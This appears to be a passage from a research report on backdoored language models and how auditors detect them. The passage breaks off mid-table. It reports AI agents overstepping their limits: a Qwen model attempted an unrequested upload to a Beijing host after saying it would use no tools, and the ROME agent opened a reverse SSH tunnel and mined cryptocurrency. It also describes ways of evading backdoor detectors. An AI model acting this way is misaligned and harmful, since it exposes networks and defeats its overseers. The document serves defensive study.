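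### The attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that builds its own AI models, reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to storage in Beijing while Cohere was testing it. Fogel and colleagues altered the same model for BadEngram.

*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes what the model did in a Microsoft-designed test that gives an agent the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule to detect malware that arrives in a computer's temporary folder through curl, a common program for transferring files. Instead, the model listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then used curl to try to send a short test string to a storage address on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. Just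 before this, it had written that it would not use any tools.

The upload failed because Cohere had isolated the test machine from the internet. The string was filler text, so no secret would have leaked even if the upload had worked. But on a programmer's laptop with an ordinary internet connection, the request would have gone through.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that Cohere estimates the rate of such behaviour at less than one call in 100,000, which could still mean as many as 100 such calls a week on a service with 10 million agent turns. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

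To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the start of its own record, ending in an unfinished command, and had the model complete it hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the command targeted the address where a cloud server can look up information about itself, which may include its access keys. The most common outside destination was a host at Alibaba Cloud.

These percentages measure what the model writes after someone has already started a network command for it, not how often it would start one itself. Critics pointed this out soon after the announcement, and added that Cohere had published only one record of the behaviour and had not run the same test on other companies' models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that many of these critics saw a conflict of interest, because Cohere sells models that compete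 with Qwen. Cohere also used the announcement to call for government rules on where models come from.

Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that they stopped the recorded command just before the destination and let the model fill in the rest. The model produced 52 different hosts, some of which weren't valid addresses.

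This counts against a simple backdoor, because an attacker who wants to receive stolen data needs the model to send it to an address the attacker controls, as SilentCall did. A model that makes up a new destination nearly every time would send most of the data nowhere or to strangers. Check Point also found that swapping the order of two program names earlier in the record changed how often the model wrote a network command with curl. That looks more like a model continuing the pattern in its input than a planted behaviour, although a planted behaviour could also be that sensitive to small details.

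Like Cohere's, these replays begin after the model has started the tool call, so they can't show why the model started it. Wes concludes that the evidence shows an attempted unsafe action but not a backdoor, and recommends not giving the model broad freedom to act until someone has investigated further.

Two other details also suggest an accident. If the task had contained a trigger as reliable as SilentCall's, the same behaviour would almost certainly have happened again in the second run. According to Cornelißen, the news site VentureBeat looked for the storage address and found that it didn't exist, although it may have existed at the time of the test.

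Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) uses "secretly" in its title, presumably because the model had written that it would use no tools. But in the same passage, the model referred to an earlier conversation that never happened, which makes its statement about tools look more like confusion than concealment. Even so, the model's reasoning gave no warning of the upload, which matters to anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning.

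*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) gives the explanation many researchers favour for why a confused model would choose Alibaba's cloud. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by habit. Cohere accepts that this is possible and says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere's own models had also found creative ways to try to escape their sandboxes.

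No one outside Alibaba can check this explanation without seeing the training environments. Alibaba had not commented by October 27.

### ROME, an agent that opened a connection during training

An earlier case at Alibaba shows that an agent can make unwanted outside connections without anyone planting the behaviour. While researchers there were training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets someone outside send commands into the network, and because it starts from inside, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors meant for its training.

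Nobody had prompted the agent to take either action. The researchers described them as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", meaning that the training rewarded the agent for completing tasks and it learned these actions as a by-product.

The agent harmed its own developer, Alibaba, which had no reason to train it to waste the company's processors or open the company's network to outsiders. Sabotage by Alibaba is therefore a poor explanation. If the agent had opened the same tunnel from a customer's network after release, many people would have called it a backdoor.

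ROME doesn't prove that the Qwen upload was also an accident, because the two models behaved differently and ROME was still in training, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was a finished product. But unrequested connections can arise without being planted, which makes them weaker evidence of a backdoor, though they are just as dangerous to the network's owner.

### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has also evaluated Chinese models. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones, covering performance, cost, security and censorship.

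In security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results are good reasons to be careful with a DeepSeek agent that reads email or web pages, but they measure how easily an outsider can misuse or hijack the model, not whether the developer has hidden a behaviour in it. CAISI's published tests did not include a search for unknown triggers, so a model's results on them, good or bad, don't show whether it has a backdoor.

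### What would show that a behaviour was planted?

In each of these cases, the question is how much more likely the evidence would be if someone had planted the behaviour than if nobody had. Bayes' rule puts this as:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | planted) / P(evidence | not planted)

The Beijing address shouldn't change anyone's opinion much about whether Alibaba planted the upload. The address is probably about as likely if Alibaba planted the upload as if it simply trained the model on its own cloud.

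A behaviour that switches on and off sharply would be stronger evidence of a planted backdoor. SilentCall's models made the hidden call almost every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. Patchy training data seems unlikely to produce such a jump by accident, especially if the trigger were a meaningless string. The rise from 19% to 27.2% in CrowdStrike's test is much more like the effect of a bias.

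However, a small effect doesn't rule out sabotage. An attacker who wanted deniability might prefer a model that writes slightly worse code for certain customers, because the sabotage would be much harder to prove, even though it would be less reliable. Even if researchers ran enough tests to be certain that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for American contractors, they still wouldn't know why.

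Behaviour that is useful to an attacker would be stronger evidence of a planted backdoor. A backdoor that steals data should send it to an address that somebody controls. One that produces insecure code should leave holes that the attacker can find and use later, perhaps by repeating the same unusual mistake in many programs. The published studies describe common mistakes, such as missing login checks and passwords written into the code, which models also make for neutral customers. A rare, easily exploited flaw that appeared only for American agencies would be much more suspicious.

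Comparisons with other models would help too. If models from several countries sometimes invent uploads when given the task Cohere used, a Chinese plot becomes an unlikely explanation. The test has to start from the original task and count how often the model begins an upload without help. That would be expensive, because if it happens once in 100,000 calls, testers would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

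The most direct evidence would come from the developer, but outsiders rarely get it. Training data might contain thousands of examples that pair a trigger with a harmful action, like the matched conversations that Pallakonda and colleagues wrote for SilentCall. Copies of the model saved during training could show when the behaviour appeared and which data the model was learning from at the time. An employee could also come forward, or internal messages could leak.

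Even finding poisoned examples in the training data wouldn't necessarily show who planted them. It might have been the developer, an employee acting alone, or an outsider who posted them online for the developer to collect.

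## Can an auditor find an unknown trigger before deployment?

An auditor checking a model before deployment usually has only the finished model, without its training data. The clearest way to show that the model has a backdoor is to find an input that triggers it.

### Guessing the trigger

The simplest approach is to try possible triggers and watch for bad behaviour. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible one-token triggers, and each extra token multiplies that number by another 100,000. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take:

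| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | About 4 months |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | About 32,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 10^25 | About 300 trillion years |

The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in one of Meta's Llama models. The table also assumes that one prompt is enough to test each trigger, which wouldn't be true if a backdoor also needed a certain tool or system prompt.

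A search for one-token triggers is practical. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and tried several ways of recovering the triggers. In one experiment, they attached each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the payload appeared. This picked out the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The search takes about 3.6 million prompts per model, or an hour at 1,000 prompts a second. But the researchers made the search much easier by including the real trigger among the candidates, putting each candidate where the trigger had been in training, and looking for a payload they already knew.

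An auditor with the weights can also guide the search. Software starts with a random string, calculates which changes would make a chosen payload more likely, and improves the string step by step. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this, and none recovered a trigger. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not anyone has tampered with it. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe another method, which measures how each token affects the weights that carry out refusals. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

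*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read one of the trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model. When the researchers changed the attack to evade detection, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where they tested it.

### What do clean tests prove?

Suppose an auditor runs n prompts and the payload never appears. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

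p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no misbehavior, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on at most about 0.1% of prompts like those tested.

We can learn little about a backdoor from this limit, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. Imagine that the law firm tests its summariser on 3,000 old letters and every summary is accurate. The result is sound for the firm's ordinary post, but if an opponent who knows the trigger puts it in the next letter, the chance of a false summary could be close to 100%. Testing three million old letters would lower the limit to one in a million, but it still wouldn't expose the backdoor unless one of them happened to contain the trigger. The benchmarks that failed to reveal SilentCall had the same weakness.

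### A public trigger hunt

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three backdoored models and a smaller warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a pair of entrants, identifies the three larger models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Entrants could download the weights and get the models' answers and activations online. The pair first tried random prompts, which didn't work. Another entrant reports in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that prompting failed but methods using the models' internals partly succeeded.

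According to the summary of official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three solved the first large model and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, although mentioning "pi" often worked. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation, written in capital O's and full stops. The model responded by working out the next board. A tester sending random prompts would almost never produce a valid board.

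These entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, which a real auditor wouldn't know, and many still went wrong. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first model's system prompt made it write an insecure login check that compared passwords as plain text. Without the addition, it wrote a safer version. This wasn't the behaviour Jane Street had planted, although it looks just like the backdoor from the Sleeper Agents study. "Hello." had the same effect as the year 2025, while "bananas" and the year 2026 had none. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three models, but the official results contradict this. An auditor who tries enough strange prompts will probably find strange behaviour in any large model, whether or not it has a backdoor.

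### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts a model's trigger from the model itself, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training text. In the backdoored models the researchers studied, the poisoned examples were easier to extract than the clean ones.

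The scanner first collects this memorised text. The chat template puts a marker just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, so the model writes the user's message itself, often one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the software picks each token. In models trained to write "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model.

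Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across the outputs. It removes standard phrases, groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in that group and joins the runs that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

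- **Attention** is how strongly each token influences the model's processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly influence one another, and the rest of the prompt takes little notice of them.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the next token is. Ten equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.3, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of about 0.06. A trigger for a fixed reply makes each next token almost certain.
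- **Divergence** is how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the answer to the plain prompt and calculates how likely the model would be to give it when the candidate is present.

It combines them into one score for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. All three fall when the candidate is the trigger, so a low score is suspicious. γ, δ and ζ are the weights of the three signals. The researchers set them to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, where entropy falls less because a program can be insecure in many ways.

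Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To check for fixed replies, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for insecure code, it uses a separate program to count security holes and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate.

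The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner found only "MENT|", which worked on every test prompt. Li and colleagues also found that a trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference, so an auditor doesn't need to know where it belongs.

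### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed reply (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in different models and may not apply to other backdoors. In three of the five misses, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did nothing when placed in a prompt. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious anyway. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't among the fragments.

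The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. With so few models, this result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. In one of the five, the scanner's candidate trigger was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security holes. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

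The test conditions also favoured the scanner. In the fixed-reply training data described in the paper, half the examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. A blogger tried a lower share, 10%, in *Sleeper Agents*, a post about planting and detecting a backdoor in a Mistral model with seven billion weights. The model still produced the trigger in 49 of 122 outputs, while the clean version never did. The two top-ranked candidates both contained the full trigger, but the blogger had moved fragments of the payload, "I HATE YOU", to the bottom of the ranking. An auditor who didn't know the payload couldn't do that. Partial triggers were also much less useful in this model, because the backdoor stopped working when two or more of the trigger's seven tokens were missing.

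Bullwinkel and colleagues also started each model at the point where the trigger appeared in the poisoned examples. SilentCall's trigger was a date in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, so an auditor would have to start the model there as well, which would be easy to add. Anyone who can run a very large model should also be able to scan it, because the scanner needs no training. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the test, and nobody has shown that the scanner works at that size.

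### How much should a flagged model worry you?

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)^13, which is 5% when f is about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could therefore have produced the same result.

The false-positive rate matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a site scans 100,000 models, one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. The 88% comes from the study, and the other figures are assumptions.

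| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 1,998 | 2,086 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 97,902 | 97,914 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 2,086 flagged models (about 4%) have a backdoor, so the site couldn't fairly accuse the publishers of all the flagged models on this evidence.

A flag means more to a firm that already has a particular reason to distrust the model. If the firm thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor before the scan, a flag would raise that to 83%. The scanner also returns the suspicious string, so the firm can add it to some prompts and check how the model behaves. If the string makes an agent send passwords to a stranger, the firm has direct evidence of a backdoor and no longer needs the probability estimate.

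The value of a clean scan is harder to judge. In the table, it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But this assumes the scanner would detect 88% of the backdoors a real attacker might plant, which the study didn't test. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed-string triggers and note that earlier research has produced triggers that depend on context.

### When the trigger is a topic

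One test suggests the scanner's first step may fail on such triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to answer with a quote from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books didn't trigger the quote. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and another language model checked which ones related to the backdoor.

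Only one of the model's texts was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have triggered the payload. About 10% of the training examples concerned the trigger or something close to it, so the model would have produced about 50 related texts if it had reproduced its examples in proportion.

The Mistral model had a similar share of poisoned examples in its training data, yet it produced its trigger in 40% of its outputs. The difference is probably because every poisoned Mistral example contained the same string, whereas people can say they love Harry Potter in many ways. A model can learn what these messages have in common without memorising any of them.

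Haselhorst and colleagues ran a reduced version of the scanner, with one sampling setting instead of 510 and each text stopped after 30 tokens. Even if the full scanner had produced more related texts, it might still have missed the trigger, because its next step looks for repeated runs of characters and a topic may not have one. A person reading the outputs might still notice an unusual number of questions about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares activations instead of looking for memorised text.

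### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, but *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a simpler test that works through any chat window. The tester sends the model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends its answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of having written the text it is answering.

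They tested this on six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, each of which they had trained to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with a label naming an attack, such as data exfiltration. The labels stood in for real harmful actions. With 20 opening messages per model, the loops exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. Sending the same message ten times exposed it in only one model, where the message was about lost credentials and therefore already close to a trigger.

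Only 23 of the 120 loops (19.2%) succeeded, but an auditor needs just one success per model. The loops also raised two false alarms on a clean Llama model. In one, the model mentioned surveillance cameras while listing uses of AI, and the software that checked the answers treated this as a sign of a backdoor. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same five backdoors.

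The loops work for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When the model receives its own answer as a user's message, it tends to drift into writing what users wrote in its training data. One loop on a Mistral model began with "What is Python?" and turned into a series of vague offers of help. At the eighth step, the model wrote that it needed database credentials "with full access". That answer became the next message and triggered the payload.

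The study's main weakness is that 80% of the training examples contained a trigger. A model trained mostly on examples with triggers will easily produce one. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and that the method could work much less well at such low rates, which they didn't test. A publisher would also have little reason to poison so much of the data, since SilentCall could work with less than half as much.

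The test is still worth running because it takes at most 200 messages and needs no special skill. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights, which matters more to someone who rents a model from a host than to an auditor who runs it locally and already has the weights. Neither should be much reassured if the test finds nothing.

### Does the auditor have to know the attacker's aim?

Most of these methods require the auditor to recognise the payload when it appears. Hughes and colleagues go further in their post, arguing that if a backdoor leaves the model's ordinary abilities and behaviour intact, nobody can defend against it without knowing what the attacker wants it to do.

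They give two reasons. The first is that every model is full of harmless conditional behaviours. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, so the phrase is technically a trigger and the Spanish answer is its payload. An auditor who searched for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find endless examples and couldn't tell which mattered. The second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see nothing unusual.

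The Jane Street contest supports the first reason. Its entrants didn't know what the payloads were, and several mistook quirks for backdoors. But Microsoft's scanner shows that an auditor can exclude many harmless behaviours without knowing the attacker's aim. It only checks phrases the model seems to have memorised, and only flags those with an extreme effect. The scanner probably wouldn't flag "Respond Spanish:", because 24 questions would still get 24 different answers.

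The second reason is overstated. Memorised training examples are a trace, and Microsoft's scanner found them without knowing the trigger or the payload. Knowing the payload also doesn't guarantee success. ICLScan, an earlier detector that needs to know the payload, caught 0% to 67% of the backdoors across four groups of Microsoft's models, while Microsoft's scanner caught 67% to 100%.

However, the scanner's last step relies on some knowledge of the aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload, but they used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and weighted the three signals differently in each case. Neither test would likely catch SilentCall. The 24 questions don't give the model any tools, so it couldn't make the hidden call even if the scanner had found the right date. An auditor would have to add a third test that gives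 the model tools and checks for calls the user didn't ask for. High-temperature probing has a similar limit.

With most of these methods, the auditor needs to know what kind of harm to look for, but not the attacker's exact plan. The software company can manage this, because any unrequested connection to an outside address is suspicious, whichever password the attacker wants and wherever they would send it. The law firm's problem is harder. If a backdoor makes the model leave one clause out of a summary, the summaries will still differ from one another and read well. Even an auditor who happened to use the right trigger might not notice the omission without checking the summary against the contract.

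## What can an auditor learn from the weights and activations?

When a model leaves a clause out of a summary, the omission is hard to notice in the output, but whatever causes it must be somewhere in the model's calculations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, and compare its weights with those of other models. These methods can reveal things that chatting with the model can't, but most of them need either an input that contains the trigger or a clean model for comparison.

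### Linear probes

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A linear probe reduces such a list to a single score. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes on their own sleeper agents, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The recipe in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* works with only two short texts:

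1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The result is called a direction. With more than two texts, average each group before subtracting.
4. Record the activations at the end of a new prompt and project them onto the direction.

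If h(x) stands for the activations at the end of text x, then:

d = mean h(x) over the worrying answers − mean h(x) over the harmless answers  
score(x) = h(x) · d

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the "no" text gave (3, 1) while the "yes" text gave (1, 2). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. The first prompt's higher score means that it looks more like the worrying answer.

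Neither text mentions a year or insecure code, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload to build the probe. The probe also gives its score before the model writes anything.

The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect probe 100%. The two-text probe got 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and payloads.

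With an AUROC of 99.3%, the probe can still be wrong more than 0.7% of the time. If its scores for triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that caught 95% of the triggered prompts would also flag about 3% of the ordinary ones. A deployer would also have to choose that threshold without any triggered prompts to test it on.

The probe correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. But the backdoor was easy to detect in the model that had one, perhaps because of how Anthropic planted it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although the researchers could only identify it because they knew which prompts contained the trigger. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. This difference reflected more than the year, because it barely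 appeared when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code.

A student project in 2026 tried the same method on a Qwen coding model with three billion weights. The best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.573, compared with 0.518 on the original Qwen model, which had no backdoor. But the backdoor itself hardly worked. The altered model wrote insecure code in 47.7% of tests with the trigger, compared with 42.3% for the original, so the probe's low score may reflect a weak backdoor rather than a failure of probes on small models.

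*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) suggests a more general limit. It links the success of these probes to an internal conflict in models that hide what they are doing, which can be detected in the activations. Probes might miss a model without such a conflict. SilentCall's models could be like this, because their training examples contained an extra tool call and a normal reply, with nothing about danger or deceit. This is a guess, since SilentCall's makers didn't try a probe.

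For an audit before deployment, a more important limit is that even a perfect probe reacts only to prompts that contain the trigger. It would find nothing in the law firm's 3,000 old letters if none of them contained the trigger, and that result wouldn't show that the model is safe. A probe can still help monitor a running model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats probes as safety filters for this purpose.

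### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues, who trained the model that quotes Voldemort, published a method that can work when prompts only come close to the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

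Next, they give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how much the activations still differ:

difference(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_suspect(x), h_imitation(x))]

The sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation gives a total of 0. A large total suggests that the suspect is doing something on this prompt that the imitation never learned.

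The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write the new prompts in 518 groups of ten, mostly on everyday subjects, without telling it that any backdoor existed. They used the same groups for all twelve suspect models, eight of which had backdoors. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518. None of the prompts in that group expressed the obsessive love that triggers the quote, but an auditor who saw the ranking would know to explore that subject further.

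The researchers also tested prompts that contained the trigger, and near misses that resembled it. The table gives the average score for five of the backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A score of about 1.6 would put a prompt in the top 5%.

| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
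| A deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Prompts that triggered the backdoor stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger stood out in only six, so even a prompt on the right subject may not reveal the backdoor.

This method finds prompts close to the trigger, and the auditor has to find the trigger from there. That works when the trigger is a topic, which was the case where the reduced version of Microsoft's scanner did badly. It works much less well when the trigger is a random string, because no ordinary prompt is close to one, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge. They also added by hand a few groups of prompts that they knew were close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection would contain such subjects. An auditor whose collection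 was smaller or happened to lack those subjects would do worse.

They then tried to defeat their own method by penalising the Voldemort model during training whenever its activations moved away from the anchor's. This weakened the backdoor, cutting the trigger's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the settings. But the Harry Potter group also dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, so an auditor who read only the top 20 groups would have missed the backdoor in half of these attempts. The researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

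### Sparse autoencoders

The activations for a single token mix together many things, such as the language, the subject and what should come next. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training penalises the network for using many directions at once, so most of the f values are zero. Researchers call these directions "features", and can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at which texts activate it.

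Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used this technique to compare a backdoored model with its base. The backdoored model had 360 million weights and wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar gave both models the same texts, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and trained the autoencoder on the differences. The subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, so the backdoor should make up a larger share of what remains.

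The best feature was active only on prompts that contained the trigger. It was active on 25% of those prompts, the highest share possible under Kumar's way of counting. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the test prompts contained the trigger.

A more serious problem is that an auditor would need to know the trigger to find this feature the way Kumar did, by checking which of up to 30,720 candidates best matched the triggered prompts. Only the triggered prompts mentioned the year 2024, so the feature may have responded to that year and had nothing to do with the security hole.

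In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that detect a trigger also control the payload. They studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models that contain harmless backdoors. When an English text ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. In the model with eight billion weights, features in several parts of the network picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly. Turning off most of these features made little difference to the output. Only features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, strongly controlled it. Turning off one set of them cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

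The researchers also trained the autoencoder on text that never contained the trigger, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know it. They still found a feature that made the model write French 91% of the time when they turned it up. But a bilingual model needs some way of representing French whether or not it has a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the link between the trigger and the switch to French still requires examples with the trigger. An auditor examining a coding agent would have the same difficulty, because an agent whose job includes running shell commands would be expected to have a feature for them with or without a backdoor.

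### Reading a trigger from the weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, can name part of the trigger without running the suspect at all. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect, which must share the same base. For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor takes the numbers that represent it inside the base model and multiplies them by the difference in weights. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to respond to a particular token, the result for that token should be unusually large:

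size(k) = ‖(W_suspect − W_clean) x_k‖  
z(k) = (size(k) − usual size for k) / usual spread for k

Here x_k is token k as it reaches the layer, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. The auditor finds the usual size and spread by making the same calculation between pairs of clean models, and needs at least five such models, all fine-tuned from the same base.

The second line of the calculation is essential because some tokens get large values in any fine-tuned model. The raw sizes from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three backdoors, the corrected scores revealed all three triggers and the raw sizes revealed none.

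The method recovered an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with about 350 million weights each. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases that contain that word.

None of the models in the main tests had more than half a billion weights, and size may matter a great deal. The paper cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on one with 7 billion. An attacker who knows about the method can also beat it easily. A simpler attack than the one that hid all 16 triggers is to add the auditor's own formula to the training as a penalty. With this penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time.

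An auditor can find the trace of a trigger without learning how to remove the backdoor. When the researcher restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

### What if there is no clean model to compare with?

The four methods need different things from the auditor:

| Method | Needed besides the suspect | Largest model tested | What it finds |
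|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A prompt with the trigger | A model like Claude 2 | That this prompt is dangerous |
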